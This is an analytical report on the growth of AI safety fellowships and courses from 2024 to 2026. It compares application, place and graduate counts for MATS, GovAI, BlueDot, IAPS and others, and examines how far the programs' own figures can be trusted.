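# The expansion of AI safety fellowships and research training programs, 2024–2026

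## What the programs are and how their growth can be measured

AI safety training programs are courses, bootcamps and fellowships that prepare people to work on the risks of advanced AI. Technical researchers look for ways to build AI systems that people can control, that act as people intend and whose inner workings people can interpret. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, a course listing, describes all three problems as unsolved. AI governance, the policy side, deals with the laws, standards and company rules that might limit the same risks.

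For most of its short history, AI safety had no standard way to enter the field. According to BlueDot Impact, a handful of people at Cambridge who wanted to start in 2021 found no courses or career paths, so they set up reading groups, which grew into the nonprofit's online courses. Universities did not teach the work either, as the podcast host Nathan Labenz remarks in Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. His guest, Ryan Kidd, co-directs MATS, the largest research fellowship, and Kidd's description of what employers want helps explain why fellowships took hold. Employers look for a finished piece of research with the candidate's name on it and a reference from someone they already trust. Outsiders struggle to get these, and a fellowship gives them a chance to do so. For a fixed term, usually three to six months, selected people do research or policy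 work under a mentor, often on a stipend.

Employers could train beginners themselves but mostly don't because, according to Kidd, they are growing too fast to supervise them. He mentions people at OpenAI who manage ten to twenty others and, he believes, someone at Anthropic who manages eighteen. A new hire therefore has to be worth the extra management and soon take on some of it. A fellowship takes over part of that work. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, the program arranges money, housing, offices and research management, and the mentor gets research help and some practice at supervising.

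The dependence on fellowships seems fairly recent. In 2023 the funder Coefficient Giving, then named Open Philanthropy, surveyed people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), an essay by one of its grantmakers, reports that 25 percent of the 329 respondents listed a university group among the four main influences on their careers, while 2 percent listed MATS. The answers mostly reflect the years 2020 to 2022, and what first draws someone to a field may not be what gets them hired.

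### The route at the start of 2024

Entry-level training took the form of open online courses, which had far more places than fellowships. BlueDot Impact ran the best-known one. Its *Case for support 2024 2026* describes eight weeks of reading, exercises and weekly small-group discussions, followed by four weeks on a project of the student's choosing. BlueDot Impact estimated the workload at about five hours a week. Students received no stipend and paid no fee up front. Jones's *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (2024) reports that the staff had considered charging, but several strong candidates, especially civil servants and students, said the cost would stop them. The staff read over a thousand applications for the March 2024 round. Acceptance rates varied widely with how applicants had found the course. Jones's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment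 March 2024)* (2024) gives a rate of 63 percent for those who had heard of it through the forum LessWrong and 14 percent for those who came through LinkedIn advertisements.

A bootcamp teaches skills intensively over a few weeks and does not require original research. The third round of ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, ran in London from 8 January to 2 February 2024, nine to five on weekdays. Participants built and trained language-model components, worked through reinforcement learning, and spent the last week replicating a published paper. The organisers expected 10 to 15 people in person and 20 to 40 online. They set a higher admission standard for in-person applicants because those places were scarcer. They paid no stipend, but in-person participants got meals, £500 toward travel and £1,000 toward housing.

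Part-time mentored projects let people try research without leaving a job or a degree. SPAR's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* described SPAR in 2024 as a volunteer program that typically lasted three months and took 5 to 15 hours a week. Student groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford organised it, and it matched students around the world with advisers who had proposed projects. Selection therefore depended partly on whether an adviser wanted a particular student, much as it does in the full-time fellowships.

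In winter 2023–24, MATS drew 429 applicants and admitted 63, or 15 percent, to its main research phase. Mentors chose their own fellows, and Rocket and colleagues report acceptance rates from 2.6 percent for one mentor to 33 percent for another. Fellows could expect $4,800 a month, at $30 an hour. The summer 2023 round had paid $40 an hour for eight weeks, but MATS cut the rate after alumni said they would have come for less. MATS described its ideal candidate as someone with the knowledge taught in BlueDot's alignment course and technical research experience at postgraduate level. BlueDot's course could therefore be a step toward MATS, although MATS encouraged people without this background to apply anyway.

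The next step was a permanent, salaried job. MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs in early to mid 2024, and 72 of them (46 percent) responded. Of the respondents, 49 percent were working or interning in AI alignment or the related field of AI control. Another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently, which can be a career or a temporary stage before one.

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* proposes picturing the programs as a grid, with readiness on one axis and track (technical, policy and governance, or generalist) on the other. People in the field often picture a ladder, but the grid seems closer to how people move through the programs. Catherine Brewer, whose story appears in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, went from an Oxford student group to the ERA fellowship, then to a second fellowship at GovAI, a governance research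 centre, and then to a grantmaking job, without doing a bootcamp.

### Why new kinds of AI might draw people in

Two technical developments in this period were reasoning models and agents. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. The first became publicly available in September 2024. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, for example by writing a program, running it and fixing errors.

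Either could bring people into AI safety by making the danger seem nearer. It is easier to worry about a system that acts for hours without supervision than about one that completes sentences. According to the same essay, Adam Kaufman, now at the research group Redwood, became more convinced that the problem was urgent as language models kept getting smarter, and he later went through MATS. His account is a single recollection about language models in general.

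The other, less flattering explanation is that a fellowship in AI safety becomes a good way into AI as AI becomes the most exciting and best-paid part of the technology industry. In a discussion under the heading *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, one participant complains that some newer entrants lose interest when the talk turns to AI strategy, but allows that they may be better machine-learning researchers than the early cohorts. This is also an impression, and a contested one. A count of applications can't separate people who apply out of fear from those who apply out of ambition.

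Agents may also change who feels able to apply. Kidd expects coding agents to lower the minimum technical skill needed for safety research, which would widen the pool of applicants. But agents could also discourage people from applying. A commenter on the Coefficient Giving essay guesses that perhaps half of those who start in the next year will always be worse at research than AI systems.

Applications can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. BlueDot rebuilt its website in early 2024, after its search traffic had barely changed for a year. Google then showed its pages about sixteen times as often, and clicks nearly tripled. Jones is cautious about crediting the rebuild, since BlueDot was also running more courses and interest in AI safety was growing. But all of this happened before the first reasoning model came out, and someone who looked only at the curve for the whole year might easily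 attribute the increase to that model.

### Applications, applicants, places and graduates

People tend to conflate four quantities when they describe growth. An application is one submission to one program. An applicant is a person, who may submit several applications. A place is one position in a cohort, the group that a program admits to one round. A graduate is someone who finished a program. The invented figures below start from 400 people who each apply to two programs, and assume that the programs fill every place and nobody takes two.

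| Invented case | Applicants | Applications | Places | Graduates | Places ÷ applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 400 | 800 | 60 | 50 | 7.5% |
| Each person applies to four programs | 400 | 1,600 | 60 | 50 | 3.75% |
| Twice as many people apply | 800 | 1,600 | 60 | 50 | 3.75% |
| Programs double their places | 400 | 800 | 120 | 100 | 15% |
| Places double but more people drop out | 400 | 800 | 120 | 50 | 15% |

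The second and third cases have the same application totals and acceptance rates. But in one of them nobody new has become interested in AI safety, and each person's chance of getting a place somewhere is 15 percent, as it was in the starting year.

People probably apply to more than one program. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) describes one person's applications to several programs in a single winter. MATS alone took 22 hours: 4 on the general form, 13 on questions for particular streams (a stream is one mentor's or mentor team's line of research, with its own selection), 2 on a coding test and 3 on a work test. yeedrag recommends putting effort into the general form because most other fellowships ask similar questions and the answers can be copied. The first application therefore takes a lot of time and the next few take fairly little,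 so each new program is likely to receive some applications from people already applying elsewhere.

Double counting can happen within one program as well. MATS lets people choose several tracks, and *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an analysis of its selection data, notes that someone who picks both the empirical and the theory track appears in the figures for each. Someone MATS rejects in winter who reapplies in summer adds two applications to the year's total. Totals also depend on whether a program includes forms that people began and abandoned or counts only completed applications, meaning those with every part required at first entry.

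The number of places does not necessarily rise with the number of good applicants, because a program can have many of them and no one to teach them. The number of volunteers and staff who could lead discussions limited the size of BlueDot's March 2024 course. MATS was short of money and mentors' time that winter, and 95 percent of its mentors said that an additional fellow would have reduced progress on their own projects. Places can also increase without any change in interest or budget, as when the lower stipend let MATS take about 18 more people than it could have afforded at the old rate.

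Even the size of a single cohort depends on who is counted. Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor, took 30 people into a month of remote training that winter and kept 10 for the research phase. The 15 percent acceptance rate leaves out the other 20. If those 20 all came from the same 429 applicants and none joined another stream, counting them would raise the rate to about 19 percent.

The gap between places and graduates is widest in the open courses. In March 2024, 93 percent of the people who had confirmed a place on BlueDot's course reached their first session, and an average of 17 percent dropped out. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reports that only 17 percent of participants submitted a project in the February 2023 round, rising to 36 percent in March 2024 and 50 percent in June 2024. A course with a fixed number of places would therefore have nearly tripled its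 submitted projects in sixteen months. Adding up graduates across programs again leads to double counting, since Brewer would count once for ERA and once for GovAI.

Of the four measures, the number of applicants comes closest to measuring interest. The numbers of places and graduates are relevant to absorption, the field's ability to turn interested people into supervised trainees and then into paid workers.

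### Who keeps the records

Program databases are the most detailed source. Program staff compile them mainly to improve how they select participants, so they have a reason to get the figures right, but they also decide which figures outsiders see.

Program staff also write the annual reports and retrospectives, partly for their funders. BlueDot's *Case for support*, which sought $5 million, reported 800 people trained in 2023 and predicted about 3,000 for 2024. A later history by BlueDot Impact gives 900 and 3,500 for the same years. A pilot course on pandemics had 100 participants in 2023, which may explain the difference for that year. At various times BlueDot has counted people who "graduated" from its courses, people it "trained" and people who have "taken" a course. With project completion at 50 percent or lower, these could be very different groups. In its impact reports, ARENA grades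 each round against four criteria of its own.

Launch announcements are reliable on dates and terms, but they can only describe plans, and organisers have an incentive to make a program sound large and well funded to attract applicants. The call for the autumn 2026 round of MATS offered ten weeks at $5,000 a month and added two tracks. It also announced a move to three cohorts a year, which could raise the annual total of applications even if no single cohort drew more.

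Outside counts come from researchers and volunteers who have less stake in any one program's success, though they may still want a striking result. They also have to rely on public data. *Where do AI safety fellows go* used LinkedIn profiles, which by its own estimate covered a third to a half of the alumni of the fellowships it chose. Fellows are also less likely to list less competitive programs on their profiles, so counts like this tend to underrepresent those programs.

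Interviews and surveys record the views of people who run programs, fund them or hire from them, most of whom benefit if others believe the field needs more training. Labenz, for example, tells his listeners that he donates to MATS and that MATS sponsors his podcast. The Coefficient Giving essay comes from a team that gave away more than $150 million in 2025, with MATS and BlueDot among its largest grantees. The essay acknowledges that some respondents to the 2023 survey came through organisations doing this kind of work, and that people answering a funder's questions may have had that funder's projects in mind.

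## MATS application records, cohort by cohort

MATS has released the number of completed applications for five cohorts in a row, from summer 2024 to summer 2026. One program can't represent the whole field, but comparing MATS cohorts at least avoids counting the same person at several programs.

### From five participants to 120

MATS began with a pilot for about five people. The organisers chose them from nominees from the course that later became BlueDot Impact's. Kidd was one of them. He told Cognitive Revolution that Victor Warlop and Oliver Zhang deserve the credit for starting the program and that his own contribution was scaling it. MATS introduced open applications with its first full-scale cohort, in summer 2022, which had 31 fellows and 7 mentors according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. It then ran two cohorts a year, in summer and winter, and added an autumn cohort in 2026.

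| Cohort | Application deadline | Applications | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | – | – | 31 | 7 |
| Summer 2023 | 7 May 2023 | 461 | 60 | 15 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 17 November 2023 | 429 | 63 | 20 or 23 |
| Summer 2024 | spring 2024 | 1,184 | 80–90 | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 6 October 2024 | 878 | 80–90 | – |
| Summer 2025 | 18 April 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 57 |
| Winter 2026 | 2 October 2025 | 1,296 | – | – |
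| Summer 2026 | 18 January 2026 | 2,210 | 120 | 100 |
| Autumn 2026 | 7 June 2026 | – | – | – |
| Winter 2027 | 6 September 2026 | – | – | – |

The counts from summer 2024 onward come from MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* and cover only completed applications. For the two 2023 rounds, MATS and Rocket et al. give applicant counts but do not say whether they included unfinished applications. Rocket et al. also give two different mentor counts for the same winter.

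The fellow and mentor numbers for summer 2026 are those MATS announced beforehand. The size of the winter 2026 cohort is less certain. In a fundraising appeal, Kidd described MATS as supporting 100 fellows twice a year. But MATS counted 446 fellows to date when it advertised the summer 2026 round and 631 alumni when it advertised winter 2027, so the two cohorts in between seem to have added about 185 people. If the summer cohort was close to 120, the winter cohort was smaller than the summer 2025 cohort of 98.

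Mentor numbers grew much faster than fellow numbers. MATS had more than four fellows per mentor in summer 2022 and 1.2 in summer 2026. Part of this change may come from how mentors are counted, since some now share a stream and supervise projects together. But more researchers also wanted to mentor. In summer 2023, MATS turned away only about two of those who expressed interest. For winter 2024–25, it received applications from 87 prospective mentors. They asked for 223 fellows in total, but the program expected to take 80. For summer 2025, it received 115 mentor applications.

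Kidd also told Cognitive Revolution that MATS had doubled every year of its history. The summer cohorts grew from 31 to 120 in four years, about 40% a year, so he may have meant staff or budget, or been counting from the five-person pilot.

### Season against season

Completed applications fell 26 percent from summer 2024 to winter 2024–25, rose 66 percent to summer 2025, fell 11 percent to winter 2026 and then rose 71 percent to summer 2026. Much of this movement is seasonal. Every summer round in the table drew more applications than the winter rounds on either side of it, so the change from one round to the next can be a misleading measure of interest in AI safety.

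About a third of the summer 2023 MATS fellows were students, compared with almost half in winter 2023–24. This doesn't fit very well with the obvious explanation that students are free in summer, though the share of students among applicants may have been different.

Comparing each round with the same season a year earlier removes the seasonal swings. Summer applications rose 23 percent from 2024 to 2025 and 52 percent from 2025 to 2026. Winter applications rose 48 percent from 2024–25 to 2026. From summer 2024 to summer 2026, applications grew from 1,184 to 2,210, a 1.87-fold increase, which is a compound annual growth rate of about 37 percent.

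The winter comparison is cleaner because the deadlines fell within a few days of the same date in both years. The summer deadline moved from 18 April in 2025 to 18 January in 2026, so the 52 percent rise took only nine months. At that pace, the rise over a full year would have been about 74 percent. This adjustment may not be right, though, since a fellowship that starts in June may draw roughly the same people whether they apply in January or April.

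A third method is to add up the applications due in each calendar year. That gives 2,062 for 2024 and 2,750 for 2025, a rise of 33 percent. The method stops working in 2026, when MATS had three deadlines.

Applications grew faster just before the period these rates cover. Summer applications rose 157 percent, from 461 in 2023 to 1,184 in 2024, and winter applications then rose 105 percent. If the 2023 counts are comparable with the later ones, the fastest growth on record came in the year to spring 2024, before the release of the first reasoning model. Growth was slowest in the year to spring 2025 and then picked up again. The true rise from 2023 was larger if the 2023 figures included unfinished forms, and smaller if they left out people whom the later figures include.

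### Kidd's growth rates

Kidd (September 2025) estimated in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* that MATS applications were growing by 70 percent per year, and asked whether AI safety as a whole was growing that fast. The most recent completed round at the time, summer 2025, had drawn only 23 percent more applications than summer 2024. In January 2026, he told Cognitive Revolution that applications were growing 1.4 to 1.7-fold a year, "depending upon how you slice it".

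The slicing does make a large difference:

| Period | Applications | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 to summer 2025 | 1,184 → 1,454 | 1.23× |
| Winter 2024–25 to winter 2026 | 878 → 1,296 | 1.48× |
| Summer 2025 to summer 2026 | 1,454 → 2,210 | 1.52× |
| Summer 2024 to summer 2026 | 1,184 → 2,210 | 1.37× |
| Summer 2023 to summer 2025 | 461 → 1,454 | 1.78× |
| Winter 2023–24 to winter 2026 | 429 → 1,296 | 1.74× |
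| Summer 2023 to summer 2026 | 461 → 2,210 | 1.69× |

Annual growth measured from 2023 is roughly 1.7- to 1.8-fold, because it includes the large jump in early 2024. Measured from later starting points, it is 1.2- to 1.5-fold. Kidd's 70 percent therefore describes growth since 2023 fairly well, but it poorly describes the year in which he gave it. His January range fits the winter rounds quite well, with growth of 1.48 over one year and 1.74 over two. He also guessed that applications would keep growing about 1.5-fold a year, and the summer 2026 round, still open at the time, drew 1.52 times as many as the previous summer's.

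Kidd may also have counted applications at a different stage. By his account, MATS had recently accepted 4 or 5 percent of people who filled in its first form and 6.5 to 7 percent of those who completed their applications to mentors. These rates imply that 1.3 to 1.75 people started for each one who finished. If the share who finish changes from year to year, started and completed applications grow at different rates. For example, if 1,000 people started and 750 finished in one year, and 1,700 started and 1,020 finished in the next, started applications would have grown 70 percent and completed ones 36 percent. Kidd doesn't say which he used, so his figure and the 1.37-fold rate could both be correct.

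### How far to trust the data

The five counts come from a set of 31 unsigned analyses of selection data, which MATS (2026) dates to 10 May 2026 and presents as groundwork for choosing the autumn cohort. The writer uses the first person in places but also mentions a caveat "saved to project memory" and a software bug fixed during "preflight", which suggests that an AI coding agent did much of the work. Whoever did it had access to MATS's own anonymised records, so the counts are probably sound, but the commentary is less careful. For example, it describes the summer 2026 pool as about twice the size of the winter 2024–25 pool, when the ratio is 2.5.

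MATS gives two totals for summer 2026, 2,210 and 2,203, because seven people had two entries each. The earlier cohorts had 14, 3, 24 and 6 duplicates, in order. With all duplicates removed, growth across the two summer intervals is still 1.37-fold a year.

The figures on applicants' education have a more serious problem:

| Cohort | Doctoral | Master's | Bachelor's | No college | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
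| Summer 2024 | 20% | 32% | 44% | 2% | 98% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 24% | 34% | 38% | 2% | 98% |
| Summer 2025 | 27% | 33% | 36% | 2% | 98% |
| Winter 2026 | 28% | 36% | 35% | 2% | 101% |
| Summer 2026 | 8% | 32% | 35% | 0% | 75% |

The bachelor's share fell from 44 to 35 percent across the cohorts, and the doctoral share rose for four cohorts before dropping 20 percentage points from one cohort to the next. This contradicts the accompanying text, which reports that the bachelor's share grew and the doctoral share shrank modestly. The summer 2026 row adds up to 75 percent because the table leaves out people with no recorded education level, who must have made up about a quarter of that pool.

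The summer 2026 figures depend on who the missing quarter of applicants were. If they resembled everyone else, the bachelor's share was about 47 percent and the doctoral share 11 percent, and applicants suddenly became less credentialed. If they were all doctoral, the doctoral share was about 33 percent and the earlier trend continued. A change in the application form could explain why doctoral applicants went missing. In winter 2023–24, 28 percent of fellows had a PhD or were studying for one, but only 10 percent had finished. If the new form no longer recorded current PhD students as doctoral, the share could have dropped from 28 to 8 percent with no change in the applicants. That explanation is a guess. Until someone accounts for the missing quarter, the table is good evidence only up to winter 2026, and up to then it shows applicants becoming more credentialed.

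MATS also says the share of applicants who were enrolled students has been stable, but it has little data to support this. The summer 2024 records have no enrolment column, and the summer 2026 figure comes from a different question.

MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26 percent of summer 2026 applicants said they had applied before. That leaves 1,633 first-time applicants, more than the 1,454 total applications in summer 2025. The number of first-time applicants therefore rose by at least 12 percent, even if everyone in the 2025 pool was new. Without a figure for repeat applicants in 2025, the exact increase is unknown. It was 52 percent if their share was the same in both years, and higher if their share was larger in 2025.

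MATS let summer 2026 applicants pick several tracks, and 1,683 of the 2,203 picked the empirical one. Another 687 picks went to theory, 445 to policy and strategy, 373 to technical governance and 277 to compute infrastructure. Since 520 applicants did not pick the empirical track, the tracks added over the years for policy and other work can't account for most of the pool.

### What changed between the cohorts

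MATS kept altering the program as it grew, and several of the changes could have moved applications by themselves.

| Cohort | Changes and terms |
|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | At least two mentors in technical governance; 80–90 fellows, up from 63 |
| Winter 2024–25 | Deadline in early October, six weeks earlier than the previous winter's |
| Summer 2025 | 98 fellows in five tracks; extension phase of 6–12 months, up from 4 |
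| Winter 2026 | 12 weeks, up from 10; MATS staff take over part of the application review |
| Summer 2026 | 120 places; January deadline; fully central first review; stipend of $15,000 for 12 weeks |
| Autumn 2026 | First autumn cohort; 10 weeks; tracks in biosecurity and in founding and field-building, making seven; $5,000 a month |
| Winter 2027 | 12 weeks; $6,400 a month; a 20-minute reasoning test; saved forms for people who applied earlier in 2026 |

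The stipend probably explains very little of the growth up to summer 2026. *Apply to MATS 8.0!* (Kidd, 2025) gives the expected stipend as $12,000 for ten weeks, or $1,200 a week, the same total as in the previous two cohorts. The summer 2026 stipend was a quarter higher, at $15,000, but it covered twelve weeks, so the weekly rate rose only to $1,250. MATS made the first substantial increase for the winter 2027 cohort, offering $19,200 for twelve weeks, or $1,600 a week.

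The length of the application window doesn't seem to affect the number of applications much either. In the five rounds with known opening and closing dates, MATS accepted applications for 25 to 30 days. Winter 2024–25, the only round that drew far fewer applications than the summer before it, had the shortest window, but only by a few days.

Central review is a more plausible cause. For winter 2024–25, MATS had people complete a general form and then apply to individual mentors, who each reviewed applications independently. It warned them that the application was longer than it first seemed, because they could see a mentor's questions only after picking that mentor. For summer 2026, only people who passed the earlier stages applied to particular streams. The total of 2,203 includes everyone who submitted the first stage, including people who might have given up under the old system when they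 reached hard mentor questions. Some of the 52 percent rise could therefore reflect an easier first step, but probably not most of it, since winter applications had already risen 48 percent when only part of the review was central.

Kidd said in January 2026 that MATS had also only just begun to market itself, by sponsoring the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and several other outlets, including the podcast he was speaking on. He expected this to keep applications growing. The podcast promoted the summer 2026 round while applications were open, so the effect of advertising cannot be separated from that of the new review process or of growing interest in AI safety.

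Language models may also have made applications easier to write. MATS forbids applicants from using them unless a particular test or form allows it, and for summer 2026 it ran nearly all the applications through a detector of AI-written text. MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* reports that applications with more suspected AI text did somewhat worse. MATS doesn't give the share of applications the detector flagged, so there's no way to estimate how many people applied only because a model did some of the writing.

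Cohort size and mentor numbers affect applications less directly. A prospective applicant with 100 mentors to choose from is more likely to find a suitable project than one with 57, and each new mentor's colleagues and online followers may hear about the program. Some of the growth in applications may therefore be a result of the program's growth rather than a reason for it.

By early December 2026, MATS had published no application totals for autumn 2026 or winter 2027. The selection analysis predicted that the autumn pool would be at least as large as the summer one, but there is no earlier autumn round to compare it with. The winter 2027 total can be compared with winter 2026, although pay rose and the review process changed between the two rounds. Summer 2027, which opens for applications on 17 December 2026, may allow a better comparison because summer 2026 also had central review.

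## Annual reports of policy fellowships and open courses

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which trains people for AI policy, gets far more applications than MATS, which mainly trains technical researchers. Applications to GovAI's fellowships rose 27-fold between 2023 and 2025, from 670 to 18,000. Applications to MATS roughly tripled over the same period, if its 2023 counts are comparable with the later ones.

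### GovAI's applications and places

GovAI's Seasonal Fellowships last three months. Fellows spend two weeks exploring the field, choose a research question with a supervisor's help, and attend seminars alongside the project. GovAI ran the program in Oxford until it moved to London in 2025, and added a Washington cohort that October.

| Year | Applications | Fellows | Cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 12 | – |
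| 2023 | 670 | 24 | – |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 2 |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 (or 74) | 3 |
| 2026 (planned) | – | about 100 | 3 |

GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) gives the number of fellows for 2022 and 2023 but not the number of applicants. The figure of 670 applicants first appeared in GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), as the starting point for a more than 14-fold rise. Organizations are more likely to publish a modest total once it makes the next one look impressive. The figure of 18,000 is from GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

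GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote in the 2024 report that applications to the fellowship had grown more than 100-fold in three years. He gave no starting figure, but if he was comparing annual totals, it must have been below 97, since the 2024 total was 9,700. If he was counting from 2021, when GovAI left Oxford University to become a separate organisation, applications grew about sevenfold in the two years to 2023 and 14-fold in the next year. He may instead have meant the three reporting years 2022, 2023 and 2024, in which case the sevenfold rise took only one year. Either way, growth was fastest in 2024. He could also have been comparing a single round with the same round three years earlier, and then the starting figure can't be calculated from the annual totals.

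An annual total doesn't show the month in which applications rose, which matters for 2024 because the first reasoning model came out that September. GovAI's recruitment calendar narrows the timing a little. The call for its winter 2025 cohort was public by 2 August 2024, when Opportunities for Youth, a website that lists funded opportunities, posted *Winter Fellowship 2025* (2024). GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2026* scheduled work tests for August, interviews for September and decisions for October. If the 2024 schedule was similar, people applied for the winter 2025 round in the summer, and for the summer 2024 round some months before that.

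Most of the 14-fold rise therefore probably came before the public could use any reasoning model, as did the fastest growth at MATS. If GovAI counts applications in the year a cohort starts, the rise came even earlier. This timing could be wrong mainly if GovAI opened applications for summer 2025 in late 2024 and counted them in its 2024 total.

Applications to GovAI rose 86 percent in 2025, but it recruited for three cohorts that year instead of two. Applications per cohort rose 24 percent, from 4,850 to 6,000. This is close to the 23 percent rise in MATS's summer applications between 2024 and 2025, though the match could be a coincidence. The Washington round may have drawn fewer applicants than the London ones, in which case the London rounds grew by more than 24 percent. According to Opportunities for Youth's *DC Fellowship 2025-26 by GovAI* (2026), applicants for the 2027 Washington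 cohort must already have the legal right to work in the United States, and the first Washington round may have had the same rule.

GovAI described the 9,700 as applicants in one report and as applications in the next, so it doesn't seem to distinguish between the two. Someone who applied to both London and Washington was probably counted twice.

Better pay may have helped a little. The stipend rose from £9,000 for winter 2025 to £11,000 for winter 2026, though London rents presumably absorbed some of that increase. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* offers £12,000.

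### Places, and the two counts for 2025

The number of GovAI fellows rose 125 percent in 2025, from 36 to 81, exceeding the planned total of a little over 60. GovAI went from two cohorts to three, and the average cohort grew from 18 fellows to 27. Its total spending nearly doubled that year, from $6.07 million to $11.9 million, although this also paid for more researchers and a new office. The program had already begun to use more supervisors from outside GovAI in 2024, which GovAI attributes partly to the fellows' growing skills.

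Most of the expansion was in these short fellowships. GovAI's one-year Research Scholar positions rose from 14 in 2024 to 15 in 2025, with 18 to 20 planned for 2026. Sixteen people finished GovAI's part-time, remote policy course in 2025.

In his introduction to the 2025 report, however, Garfinkel gives the number of fellows as 74. The figure of 81 fits the rest of the report better. It is exactly 125 percent above 36, and the 100 fellows planned for 2026 would be an increase of 23 percent from 81, which GovAI rounds to "nearly 25%", but 35 percent from 74.

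The most likely explanation is that Garfinkel's 74 counts only people in the "full-time" fellowship. GovAI sometimes changes the terms for senior professionals and academics who can't meet the usual requirements, which include working full-time in the London office, and the other seven fellows may have had such an arrangement. Alternatively, 81 people may have started and 74 finished, or one of the numbers may be out of date. The report has at least one other discrepancy, as it places the January 2025 cohort in a London office that GovAI moved into in April. Whether the correct figure is 81 or 74 makes little difference to the trend, because even 74 would be slightly more than double the 2024 figure.

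The planned 100 places are a much smaller step, and GovAI does not intend all of them for researchers. For summer 2026, it added a track for people with experience in communications, operations, fundraising and similar work.

### Scholarship-listing sites

Growing interest in AI safety alone can't explain the 14-fold rise in GovAI's applications in 2024. MATS's summer applications grew about 2.6-fold between 2023 and 2024. At that rate, GovAI would have received about 1,700 applications in 2024, about 8,000 fewer than the 9,700 it received.

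AI policy had become more prominent. In late 2023 the United Kingdom held the first global AI Safety Summit, the United States issued an executive order on AI, and the European Union was close to passing its AI Act. GovAI reported more job openings in AI governance than ever. It also noticed more mid-career and senior applicants who wanted to move from neighbouring fields, which suggests real interest. The fellowship has no strict degree requirement, so many more people could plausibly apply to it than to a program for people with machine-learning experience.

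But the fellowship is also attractive to people with no particular interest in AI. It pays a stipend and travel costs, includes lunch on weekdays, accepts applications from anywhere and can sponsor a visa. Websites that list scholarships and funded trips abroad advertise such programs for free. Opportunities for Youth and NGOBOX both posted the winter 2025 call for applications. Their readers may apply to many of the programs listed, and GovAI's first stage isn't much of an obstacle because it requires only a written application. The paid work test and the interview come later. By contrast, one applicant spent 22 hours applying to MATS.

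It is unknown how many of the 9,700 came this way. The sites could explain the jump only if they sent many more people in 2024 than in 2023, and they may have listed the program in both years.

Evidence from other programs is mixed. *Hiring Retrospective*, an account of how the ERA fellowship chose its 2023 cohort, reports that ERA accepted 31 people, or 5 percent of applicants, which implies a pool of about 620. Each referral source's share of acceptances roughly matched its share of applications, so no source had produced a disproportionate number of weak applications, at least in a year when ERA's pool was about as large as GovAI's. At BlueDot in March 2024, however, the acceptance rate for people from LessWrong was more than four times the rate for people from LinkedIn advertisements. A large new source could therefore multiply a program's applications while adding few people it would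 want to admit.

GovAI could largely settle the matter by publishing how many applicants came from each source, or how many it invited to the work test each year. If invitations had also risen 14-fold, the extra applicants would have been about as strong as the earlier ones, although GovAI may limit invitations to the number of tests it can pay for and mark. By the winter 2026 round, it was using a 20-minute automated assessment before the work test, which is a sensible way to handle thousands of applications regardless of what caused the increase.

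### The IAPS fellowship

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works on AI and national security, runs a three-month fellowship for people who want to move into policy. *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 people, ten of them senior fellows. *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* allows for up to 45 fellows in the next round, depending on the quality of the applicants. The standard stipend rose from $15,000 to $18,000 between the two rounds and the senior one from $22,000 to $24,000, with another $3,000 for fellows based in Washington or London. Neither page gives the number of applicants.

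At least six of the 28 fellows had already taken part in a fellowship, seminar or research program in AI safety or AI law, according to their biographies. Calvin Duff came from GovAI's winter fellowship, Severin Field had recently finished MATS, and Kristina Kempkey had done research at MATS and another program. The biographies are only a few sentences long, so the true number may be higher.

IAPS's dates also show how a calendar-year total can mislead. Opportunities for Africans advertised a deadline of 2 February 2026 for the 2026 cohort. IAPS then took applications for the spring 2027 cohort early enough to send its first replies by mid-October 2026. IAPS therefore had two application rounds in one calendar year (MATS had three), although the two IAPS cohorts start in different years.

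GovAI's figures have a similar mismatch. GovAI chose its January 2026 fellows in 2025, so if it counts applications by the date they arrive, the 18,000 applicants or applications include some for places not counted in the 81.

### BlueDot's participants

The open courses are much larger, and BlueDot's best-known numbers don't form a single series. The timeline in BlueDot Impact's *About us* has 400 participants in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and over 10,000 in 2026. They cover different periods:

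| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 400 | One course in 2022 |
| 900 | The year 2023 |
| 3,500 | The year 2024 |
| Over 10,000 | Everyone since 2022 |

The two middle figures are yearly, like the slightly lower ones in BlueDot's funding appeal. The last is a running total, which BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* gives as "over 10,000 people since 2022". Undated profiles give earlier versions of this total, over 5,000 in one and over 7,000 in another.

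The figure of 400 for 2022 is less than that year's full total. When BlueDot Impact set out its plans for 2024, it counted over 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses since 2022. Subtracting the 900 for 2023 leaves about 1,100. A few of those may have graduated in early 2024, and BlueDot's definitions shift, but the 2022 total could well have been as large as the 2023 total, so the apparent doubling from 400 to 900 may not have happened.

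BlueDot trained almost four times as many people in 2024 as in 2023. At the start of 2023 it relied on word of mouth and did no marketing. By the end of the year it had automated much of the administration and could launch a course every month instead of every four or five months, with the same number of staff. It then hired teaching fellows, each of whom led five to ten discussion groups, and expected the cost per student to fall from £1,200 to £550. These changes created so many more places that BlueDot could have trained far more people even if interest had stayed the same.

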